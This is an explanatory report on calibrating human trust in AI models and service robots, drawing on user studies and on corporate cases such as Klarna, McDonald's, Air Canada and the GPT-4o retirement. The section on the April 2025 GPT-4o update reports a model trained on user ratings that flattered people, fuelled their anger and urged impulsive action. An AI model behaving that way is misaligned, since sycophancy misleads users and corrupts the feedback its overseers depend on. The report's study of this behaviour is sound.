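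Lower trust also doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. In the study by Holland and colleagues, reliance changed but stated trust stayed about the same. PaperTrail's sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest change in behaviour, but its result is a reason not to treat a drop in stated trust as a success.

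In Jones and colleagues' experiments, what students said about their assistant similarly differed from how they acted. Among students who got no feedback, those whose assistant had always been wrong rated it as making more mistakes than those with a perfect assistant did (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often. Their suspicion may have been too weak to act on, or they may have formed it only when answering the questionnaire.

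### When reliability changes within months

Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that chatbots were known to get wrong. They looked in a public collection of questions for which people had rated two models' answers as both bad, but found that current models could answer most of them. They used only one of these questions and wrote the other five themselves.

Users who formed their opinion when assistants' answers were bad may now trust them too little. Suppose a user correctly learned last year that an assistant was right 70% of the time on some task, and so does the task personally, getting it right 80% of the time. That was a good decision last year. But the assistant is now right 90% of the time, so the user gets 10 fewer correct answers in every 100 than the assistant would, and has seen nothing to show that it has improved.

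Someone who keeps using the assistant should catch up with the improvement quite fast. In the model, with b at 0.4 and one error in five noticed, trust rises from 70% to 85% after ten uses of the improved version and to 90% after 20. Someone who has stopped using it for that task stays at 70%, like a customer who has given up on a shop robot. Assistant users have more chances than the robot's customers to discover the improvement, because they may still use the same program for other things.

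The evidence on overtrust goes out of date in the same way. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. If people were as confident in the answers today as they were then, many who overestimated the old models might underestimate the new ones. The finding that people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones may hold for longer, because a better model can still explain its remaining errors fluently.

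An assistant's reliability can fall as well as rise. A company that retrains an assistant to be warmer may make it less accurate, while the assistant keeps the same name. An assistant can also become wrong without changing, because the right answer can change. One question in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment, but the sources changed soon afterwards and it became Guyana.

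Researchers, like users, have to adapt when companies replace their models. By the time Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, which they had used in the first, so they switched to GPT-5. Participants relied heavily on both models for the first question, which suggests that this reliance doesn't depend on one version.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

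When a robot in a shop fails, other people can see it. Clerks can step in, and customers in the queue can learn from the failure without having to ask the robot anything. Most people use an assistant alone, so nobody else notices a wrong answer or sees them act on it. Using an assistant alone also has advantages for calibrating trust, because with no queue and no need to be polite, a user can ask the same question three times or put it to a different assistant.

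Customers also asked a shop robot for only one or two things, while they may ask an assistant for almost anything. How often the assistant is right, and how often users notice its errors, depends on the task. Suppose an assistant's code is right 80% of the time, and the user notices 90% of the errors because the program fails. Its medical answers are right 90% of the time, but the user notices only 10% of the errors. With b at 0.4, trust settles at 53% for code and 96% for medicine. The user trusts the code too little and the medical answers a little too much, and an error in a medical answer could do much more harm.

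This calculation assumes that users judge an assistant separately on each task, an assumption that isn't needed for a robot that only gives directions. If users generalise across tasks, as they do with people, code that fails may lower their trust in the assistant's medical answers, and a well-written email may raise it.

A robot's body can mislead people, but it also shows them some of the robot's limits. Shoppers could see that Fabio couldn't walk to the shelves with them. Users can't see an assistant's limits until it fails, and often not even then. An assistant also can't point at an exit or stand in front of the other door, so findings about people who follow robots through smoke don't transfer easily to people reading answers on a screen. The experiments with conversation and bare answers suggest that assistants influence people through argument, which the robot in the mock fire didn't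 use.

SoftBank could improve Pepper's answers without moving the robot. A business with one robot and one list of questions can measure that change, as SoftBank did at the Aeon mall, but people who use conversational assistants have no such measurement for their own questions.

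## What happened when chatbots and AI models were withdrawn

A business that gives up a robot has to return or store it, but one that gives up a chatbot only has to switch it off, and can switch on a better one later. McDonald's switched off its drive-through ordering system and later switched on a better one. In three other well-known cases, companies didn't give up the software. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed their staffing plans, and Air Canada had to pay a customer because its chatbot had given a wrong answer.

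### Staff cuts at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service assistant based on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Customer Experience Dive reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to show that AI could eventually replace every job.

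In May 2025, Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the recruits would log in and work remotely "in an Uber-type of setup".

This was a smaller retreat than it sounds. Klarna hoped the recruits would replace a few thousand outsourced human agents. A spokesperson said the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that the company still expected its workforce to shrink. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November, Klarna's *From returns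 to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a second assistant, which finds and buys products over WhatsApp and iMessage.

The two-thirds share is weak evidence of customers' trust, because it also depends on which inquiries Klarna sends to the assistant and how easily customers can reach a person. The 25% drop in repeat issues that Klarna reported is better evidence that the answers worked, although repeat issues would also fall if customers gave up on getting an answer.

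Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by citing a fall of 2,000 calls a week. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes that figure as a forecast, and says calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime.

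The staff's union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, where the bank conceded that workloads had risen, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that the bank offered staff the choice of keeping their jobs, being redeployed or leaving voluntarily.

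Callers may have rung again because the bot hadn't helped them, or more people may have had a reason to ring the bank that month. The number of calls is consistent with both explanations. There is better evidence that the bank's managers expected too much of the bot. Their overtrust mattered more than any caller's because they decided how many people to employ.

The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports about 120 more job cuts, after an earlier round of about 300. Automation directly affected only six of the 43 jobs cut at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest.

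### Drive-through ordering

McDonald's began testing an automated order taker with IBM in 2021. The test ran in about 100 restaurants and, according to Nation's Restaurant News, was partly meant to find out whether voice ordering could simplify operations. Customers posted videos of the system's mistakes. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes one in which the system kept adding chicken nuggets while the customers laughed and told it to stop. The system also put ketchup and butter on ice cream and picked up orders from other cars. Unnamed sources told CNBC that it struggled with accents and dialects.

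In June 2024, McDonald's confirmed that it was ending the partnership and told restaurants to turn the system off by 26 July. It declined to discuss accuracy and said it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

The videos show that the system could fail badly but not how often it did. If each of 100 restaurants took 300 automated orders a day, a system that made an absurd mistake once in 10,000 orders would still make three a day, enough for videos to keep appearing on social media. Customers also notice these mistakes easily, because they see the wrong total or find the wrong food in the bag, so the mistakes are more likely to leave them with too little trust than too much.

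McDonald's returned to voice ordering in June 2026 with Archy, the voice agent in ArchIQ, a system developed with Google. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Fired Its AI. Now It's Back With Google's* (2026) cites a franchisee's account on X, which said that about 90% of more than a million orders had needed no help from staff. In September the company reported 90% accuracy, according to Durbin's *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (2026). These are different measures, because an order can go through without help and still be wrong, and a customer can ask for a person when nothing has gone wrong. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the US rollout starts in 2027.

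Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, said that customers in the tests liked Archy because it made their orders more accurate. But ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reports that most replies to the franchisee's post were negative, and that many people said they preferred to deal with a human. Only five US restaurants were testing the system at the time, so few of these people can have used it. We can learn what they prefer from their replies, but hardly anything about whether they would trust Archy to get an order right.

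Other chains have also made progress. Checkers & Rally's, an American burger chain, has taken more than 11 million orders by voice AI this year, and the number that need help from staff has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The article also cites a mystery-shopper test at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, in which the AI completed 40% of orders without help from staff, double the previous year's rate.

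The gap between 40% at those chains and 90% at McDonald's makes it harder for customers to calibrate their trust. The systems do the same job through the same kind of speaker, so a customer who has learned at one chain that a person will probably have to take over may expect the same at the next.

Order counts aren't evidence of trust either, because drivers at a restaurant that uses voice AI have to talk to it to order, at least at first. The head of technology for KFC and Taco Bell told Kell (2026) that he didn't know anyone who had chosen a restaurant for its technology.

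### Air Canada's wrong answer

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied, but the airline refused because it didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page with this rule.

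In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. The order didn't require Air Canada to withdraw the chatbot. A year earlier, the airline had told Moffatt that it had noted the error so that it could update the chatbot.

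The tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and found this reasonable. Moffatt's reliance was overreliance because the chatbot's answer was wrong, but it was not necessarily overtrust.

Even a well-calibrated customer might have been wise to check the chatbot's answer. About C$650 was at stake, so if the chatbot was wrong about the airline's rules 5% of the time, the expected loss was about C$33, which is enough to justify opening one link. The tribunal said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another, but it was deciding who should pay for the mistake, not how careful a customer should be.

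Asking a person isn't always enough either. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day to ask how large the discount would be, and there was no evidence that the employee said anything about claims after travel.

### How the causes compare with those for robots

| Company | What it reversed | Reported cause | Latest development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Its halt to hiring | Lower quality, customers' wish for a person | AI does the work of more than 850 agents (early 2026) |
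| Commonwealth Bank | 45 job cuts | Higher workload than expected | About 120 more job cuts (2026) |
| McDonald's | Ordering system with IBM | None given, but many customers reported errors | US rollout of a new system from 2027 |
| Air Canada | Nothing, but had to pay damages | Wrong answer about a refund | C$812.02 award (2024) |

Robots and chatbots both made errors, but only the robots had mechanical breakdowns. Staff workload was also an issue with both. Commonwealth Bank's managers had to arrange overtime, and Henn na Hotel's staff had to work overtime on repairs.

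A business that rented Pepper could save money by switching to a tablet. A chatbot, however, is usually much cheaper than the people it replaces, so a business has a financial reason to keep it even when the service gets worse. Siemiatkowski said roughly this had happened at Klarna.

Liability didn't come up in any of the robot withdrawals. Fabio could waste a shopper's time but couldn't promise anyone a refund. A company's chatbot answers questions about the company's prices and rules, and customers may spend hundreds of dollars based on those answers.

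Customers can want to reach a person without distrusting the chatbot. Siemiatkowski said it was critical for Klarna's brand that customers knew they could always reach a human. Some may think the chatbot is usually right but worry about being stuck if it isn't. Others may just like talking to people, as customers at Margiotta did.

Of the four cases, only Air Canada's has direct evidence about reliance, and it comes from a single customer. At McDonald's, visible errors probably lowered trust, but nobody published a measurement. The reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are better evidence of what managers expected from AI than of what customers thought of it.

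### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. OpenAI had released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

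OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

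Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

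Customers could see most of the robots' problems, but users gave this update high ratings before its maker decided it was harmful. Those ratings were therefore misleading about how much people should have trusted the model. If you like an answer because it agrees with you, you have less reason to look for mistakes in it. The experiments on warm models are consistent with this.

### The protests over GPT-4o

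OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some users had become attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. They were not asking for the return of the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

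On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also described the earlier complaints from some subscribers, who had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The first complaint is a practical one that people might make about any tool.

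Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* links the campaign to worries about accessibility, another reason users might want a model back without being attached to it. Some business and education customers kept access through customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

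The 0.1% figure is a small share of users, but it represents 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 were a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, the great majority had moved to newer models, whether because they preferred them or because they never changed the default.

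OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of the February retirement. When it announced the end of two other models in May 2026, it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Longer notice gives people more time to test a replacement on their own tasks before they have to depend on it. They may need that time because OpenAI automatically moves old conversations to a newer model, and users may trust it as much as the old one even though it is better at some things and worse at others.

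### Jibo, Kuri and Anki

Jibo was a tabletop robot with a round screen for a face and a body that swivelled towards whoever was speaking. Its makers crowdfunded it in 2014 and began delivering it in 2017, at a price of $899. It could dance, take photographs, report the weather and answer simple questions, but by 2017 a smart speaker could do more and cost much less.

Jibo's maker sold its assets in 2018. In March 2019, owners' robots announced that the servers they depended on would soon shut down, thanked the owners for having them around, and danced. Jeffrey Van Camp described his robot's decline in the Wired article "My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart". Other owners posted videos of the farewell.

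We can't tell how common this grief was, because owners who had stopped using their Jibo had little reason to post about it. The robot's scripted farewell may also have made the grief stronger. A phone message saying that the service was closing would probably have upset fewer owners.

Still, the reaction shows that owners can correctly expect almost nothing from a robot and remain attached enough to be sad when they lose it. After more than a year with Jibo, its owners knew very well how little it could do, and it was losing even those abilities as the service failed.

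Two other makers of home robots closed at about the same time, but neither closure is much evidence about trust. Mayfield Robotics, a start-up owned by the German engineering company Bosch, stopped making its robot Kuri in 2018 after Bosch found no place for it in its business. Customers who had pre-ordered one got refunds, so many never had a robot to trust or distrust. Anki, which made the small toy-like robots Cozmo and Vector, closed in 2019 when a funding deal fell through. By its own count, it had sold more than 1.5 million robots, over 50 times the number of Pepper robots SoftBank ever made.

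### What a protest and a cancelled contract measure

Suppose an assistant's medical answers are right 80% of the time, and its maker retires it. One user protests because they believe it was right 98% of the time and don't want to lose such a good adviser. Another correctly believes it was right 80% of the time and protests because they enjoyed its jokes. Only the first overtrusted it, but both post under the same hashtag. The users who switch to the new model without complaint could also include some who overtrusted the old one and some who didn't.

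Cancelled contracts are also limited as evidence because the person who cancels usually isn't the user. McDonald's didn't say what its customers thought when it ended its test with IBM, and neither did Mizuho when it withdrew Pepper. A company can also keep a system that its customers overtrust, as OpenAI might have done with the April update if it had looked only at users' ratings.

Users' estimates of a system's accuracy are also harder to check once the system is gone. GPT-4o remained available to software developers after it left ChatGPT, so researchers could have checked the protesters' estimates against its answers. With Jibo, researchers would have had to ask users for their estimates before the servers shut down.

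## Ways to bring trust into line with performance

Designers can try to correct people's trust in a system before they first use it, during use, or after it makes a mistake. Most experiments on these approaches use answers shown on a screen, and few last longer than one session.

### Before the first use

A company can limit disappointment by promising little about what its robot can do. The Wall Street Journal describes two Japanese robots built on this principle. Lovot, a round, pet-like robot from a start-up led by a former SoftBank Robotics executive, is meant to cheer people up rather than help them with work. Panasonic introduced Nicobo, which can make flatulence sounds, in 2021 and designed it to seem vulnerable so that its owner wants to care for it.

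Lovot gives no advice, so its owners can't be misled by bad advice from it. But that also makes it unsuitable for most of the jobs that businesses gave Pepper. It is also unclear how much the animal shape matters. In Komatsu and Yamada's treasure-hunt experiment, students expected about as much of a robot dog as of a plain Lego robot. The modest description of Lovot's job may do more than its shape to keep expectations low.

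A business can also keep the humanoid and state its limits. The shop could have put a sign on Fabio saying that it could tell shoppers which section an item was in but couldn't take them there. A sign costs almost nothing and helps shoppers decide whether to ask.

A general warning that a system makes mistakes is less useful than a warning about specific topics, because it doesn't help customers tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a robot is right 96% of the time about food and 44% about household goods, and customers ask about each equally often. It is right 70% of the time overall, but 28 of every 30 wrong answers concern household goods. A sign warning that most of its mistakes are about household goods would let customers take those questions to staff and avoid nearly all the wrong answers.

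A sign stating a robot's limits helps only the people who read it, and it needs updating as the robot's performance changes. A sign giving the accuracy of the Pepper robot at the Aeon mall in early August 2017 would have been badly out of date by late September.

How a company introduces an assistant can also affect how much people use it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, a 2026 paper, reports one such effect. Less reliance is an improvement only if people were relying on the assistant too much, which is hard to judge in writing tasks because they often have no single right answer.

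### Answers that express doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested whether people rely less on wrong answers when an AI system expresses doubt. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" or an impersonal one like "It's not clear, but". These are the shares of final answers that were correct:

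| | Search engine right | Search engine wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the search engine | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| No doubt expressed | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| "I'm not sure" | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| "It's not clear" | 89% | 40% | 68% |

"I'm not sure" reduced overreliance from 67% to 52% without increasing underreliance. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

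The researchers had attached the doubts at random, so the doubts did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with an answer that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. However, people also became less willing to use the search engine (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

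People did best overall without the search engine because it was wrong half the time. Even a search engine that never expressed doubt would have improved their accuracy if it had been right more than about 75% of the time, assuming people still responded to right and wrong answers at the same rates.

Doubt would be more useful if models expressed it mainly when they were wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" don't reliably match a model's internal confidence.

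Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described pieces and GPT-4.1 chose and placed them out of the person's sight. About 64% of its choices were wrong. The researchers asked 210 people to take the place of the person giving instructions and say whether they would accept each move. Different groups saw different information:

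| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with doubt added to about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with doubt added where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding doubt to the message helped a lot when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put it, but a real assistant wouldn't have those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the doubts fell on wrong moves. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, random placement would have done almost as well.

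Newer models may ask for clarification at more appropriate times, but they still rarely ask. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the games from images, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 17% of instructions and GPT-5.5 on 6%.

### When less trust means more mistakes

Suppose an assistant is right 90 times out of 100, and a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. They will reject two more wrong answers and 18 more right ones, so the warning reduces overreliance but increases underreliance much more. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true when the answer is a drug dose, but it probably isn't when the answer is where to find an item in a shop.

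The model's own expressions of doubt in the puzzle experiment had roughly this effect. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 18. If they had the same effect with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would prevent about one mistake in every 100 moves and make people question 17 more correct ones. The measured differences weren't statistically significant, so this calculation is only an illustration. Many of the people who didn't accept a move would also have asked the AI to explain or check it, which takes time but doesn't necessarily cause a mistake.

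Random expressions of doubt worked better in the medical experiment than in the puzzle, probably because people could look up the medical answer. People who doubted a move in the puzzle couldn't look at the board. Expressing doubt about an answer is therefore most useful when people have an easy way to check it.

### Confidence labels, sources and explanations

Designers can put a confidence rating beside an answer instead of changing its wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such ratings in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some answers came with a confidence rating, some with sources and some with neither.

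The confidence ratings made little difference. People scored high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, although in one version the ratings were 85% and 30%. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer significantly affected their trust. That is unsurprising, since a confidence rating is of little use to someone who already knows whether the answer is right. The small effect beforehand is more disappointing, but people were judging a screenshot of somebody else's question, so they had little reason to study the label.

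Interviews with eight AI users suggest another reason. Some thought confidence meant the chance that the answer was right, others thought it meant how much of the answer was right, and others thought it meant how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. That person would treat a high rating as a substitute for checking, when it was meant to help them decide whether to check.

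Sources have a better record. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a made-up assistant that was wrong half the time. They varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

| Answer came with | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right |
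|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 67% |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Sources | 68% | 73% |
| Both | 77% | 80% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which few remedies do. But the best choice depends on how reliable the assistant is. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would get 74% of questions right with sources and explanations together, and 69% with sources alone.

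Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the answer they were given was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look better supported without helping anyone correct it.

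Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. In one case, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so those questions may have been easier. Still, a developer who makes explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate may remove a useful clue. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them instead.

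### Making people think before they accept an answer

Some designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on a task in which people picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photo of a meal and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people.

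When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without these designs and 48% with them. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the designs, but it was 49% among people who answered the same questions with no AI.

Across all questions, though, people found the right ingredient about equally often with and without the extra steps (57% versus 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, cancelling most of the gain. The extra steps therefore seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. They would be more useful where wrong suggestions are especially harmful.

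People found the designs with extra steps more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking (3.44 versus 3.75 out of 5). Those people also gained the most from the extra steps, so a company that chose a design by asking them which they preferred could reject the one that helped them most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts to think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task. People judged the output most accurately when the prompts were about the plan's assumptions. They judged it least accurately with "what if" prompts, which led to lower accuracy than no prompt. Differences in underreliance between the groups weren't statistically significant. Prompting people to think critically doesn't automatically help, and what they are prompted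 to think about seems to matter.

### Making errors visible and handing over to a person

Users can correct their trust only if they find out about mistakes. The precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment helped users notice them, reducing acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and leaving acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. A shop robot could do something similar by repeating the question before answering it. A customer who asked for beer and heard "You're looking for pears" would know to ignore the directions.

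Telling people directly that an answer was wrong lowers their trust considerably. Among people in the study by Warren and colleagues who saw a confidence rating, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale when they learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. This fits the earlier model, in which failures affect trust more than successes do. A system that reports only its failures could therefore push trust too low, so a fair report would also include its successes.

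An assistant can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, but users may dislike this. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate true answers, false answers and refusals that the researchers had generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

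Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more, though they could have made the system seem more careful. People rated its answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

These refusals offered people no alternative. A shop robot can refer the customer to a member of staff. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred replies that informed or redirected them over brief refusals.

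Handing questions over to staff helps more when the robot picks questions it would have got wrong. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 questions right and passes 20 to staff, who always know the answer. If it picks the 20 at random, customers get 76 correct answers. If 15 of the 20 are questions it would have got wrong, they get 85. Handing over a question the robot would have got right wastes staff time, but the customer still gets a correct answer, whereas expressing doubt about a correct answer can leave the customer without one.

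Staff need to be available and to know when to step in. The bedding-shop clerks held back because they couldn't tell when Sota's conversations were over, so a light or a message to their phones might have helped. An apology may keep a customer waiting politely until staff arrive, but it doesn't answer a question such as where to find the beer.

A business that counts every handover to staff as a failure gives its developers a reason to make the robot guess. The business would do better to count the wrong answers customers follow and the questions staff receive that the robot could have answered.

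### How to test a remedy

Participants in these experiments answered at most 26 questions, too few to show whether a remedy keeps working after people get used to it. Suppose an assistant gets five answers in every 100 wrong and expresses doubt about ten, including three of the wrong ones. The other seven doubtful answers are right. After a few weeks, users may start to ignore "I'm not sure", as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

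A trial should therefore last beyond the novelty period. The minimum of ten uses suggested earlier for robots would be too few to test the doubts, because a user would see only one doubtful answer on average. That test would need at least 100 uses per person.

Researchers also need to record what people do, not only ask them about it. In the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, people in the groups with the search engine said they had used its linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. When the system expressed doubt, people agreed with it less, but their general beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed, so a survey alone would have missed the main effect.

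User satisfaction can even be a misleading measure, because a company that used it to choose between refusals and false answers would choose the false answers.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* notes that it's also not enough to record only whether people accept each answer, because this can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. If someone opens two sources and still accepts a wrong answer, they need better sources, but someone who accepts it in two seconds may need a reason to slow down.

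### Taking the system away from some users

Researchers can also learn what a system does for its users by removing it for some of them. Meng, Long and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Usability* with Qrobot, a social robot sold for home use. They recruited autistic children aged five to ten who had used it for no more than three months, partly to reduce the risk of distressing a child who had come to depend on it. They randomly assigned the children to keep the robot or go without it for eight weeks, and 40 completed the trial.

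The average self-reported anxiety score fell from 64 to 40 among the children who kept Qrobot and stayed about the same among those who lost it. But by the end, the children who kept it scored lower than the others on social motivation, as rated by their guardians (30.2 versus 37.2), and on a test of recognising emotions (13.3 versus 16.6). One mother said her child went off to play with the robot when guests came. Another said that after losing the robot, her child had started bringing her books to read together.

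Children who kept the robot gave it 98 out of 100 for usability. A trial without a withdrawal group would have shown that the robot was popular and the children were calmer, but it could easily have missed the possible social harm.

The trial was small and relied mostly on questionnaires and interviews. Guardians knew whether their child still had the robot, which may have influenced their ratings. The paper's text gives the group sizes as 19 and 21, but its appendix lists 20 in each. For the social motivation scale, the paper cites a measure of motivation in sport, so it is unclear which questions the guardians answered. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the differences last.

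Researchers could study trust with the design used by Meng and colleagues, who didn't measure it. They could ask a company's staff how often an assistant is right on their own tasks, then take it away from a randomly chosen half of them for a month. Experts could then mark everyone's work without knowing who had used the assistant. If the people who lost it did better work than those who kept it, they had probably been accepting too many of its mistakes. If they did worse, the assistant had been helping overall, though they might still have followed some bad advice or rejected some good advice.

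To test whether a robot helps customers, a shop could remove it in randomly chosen weeks and record how long people take to find what they came for. This is easier than hiding the robot from half the customers. The test would need to run for months, because some customers would spend time looking for the robot in the first week without it.
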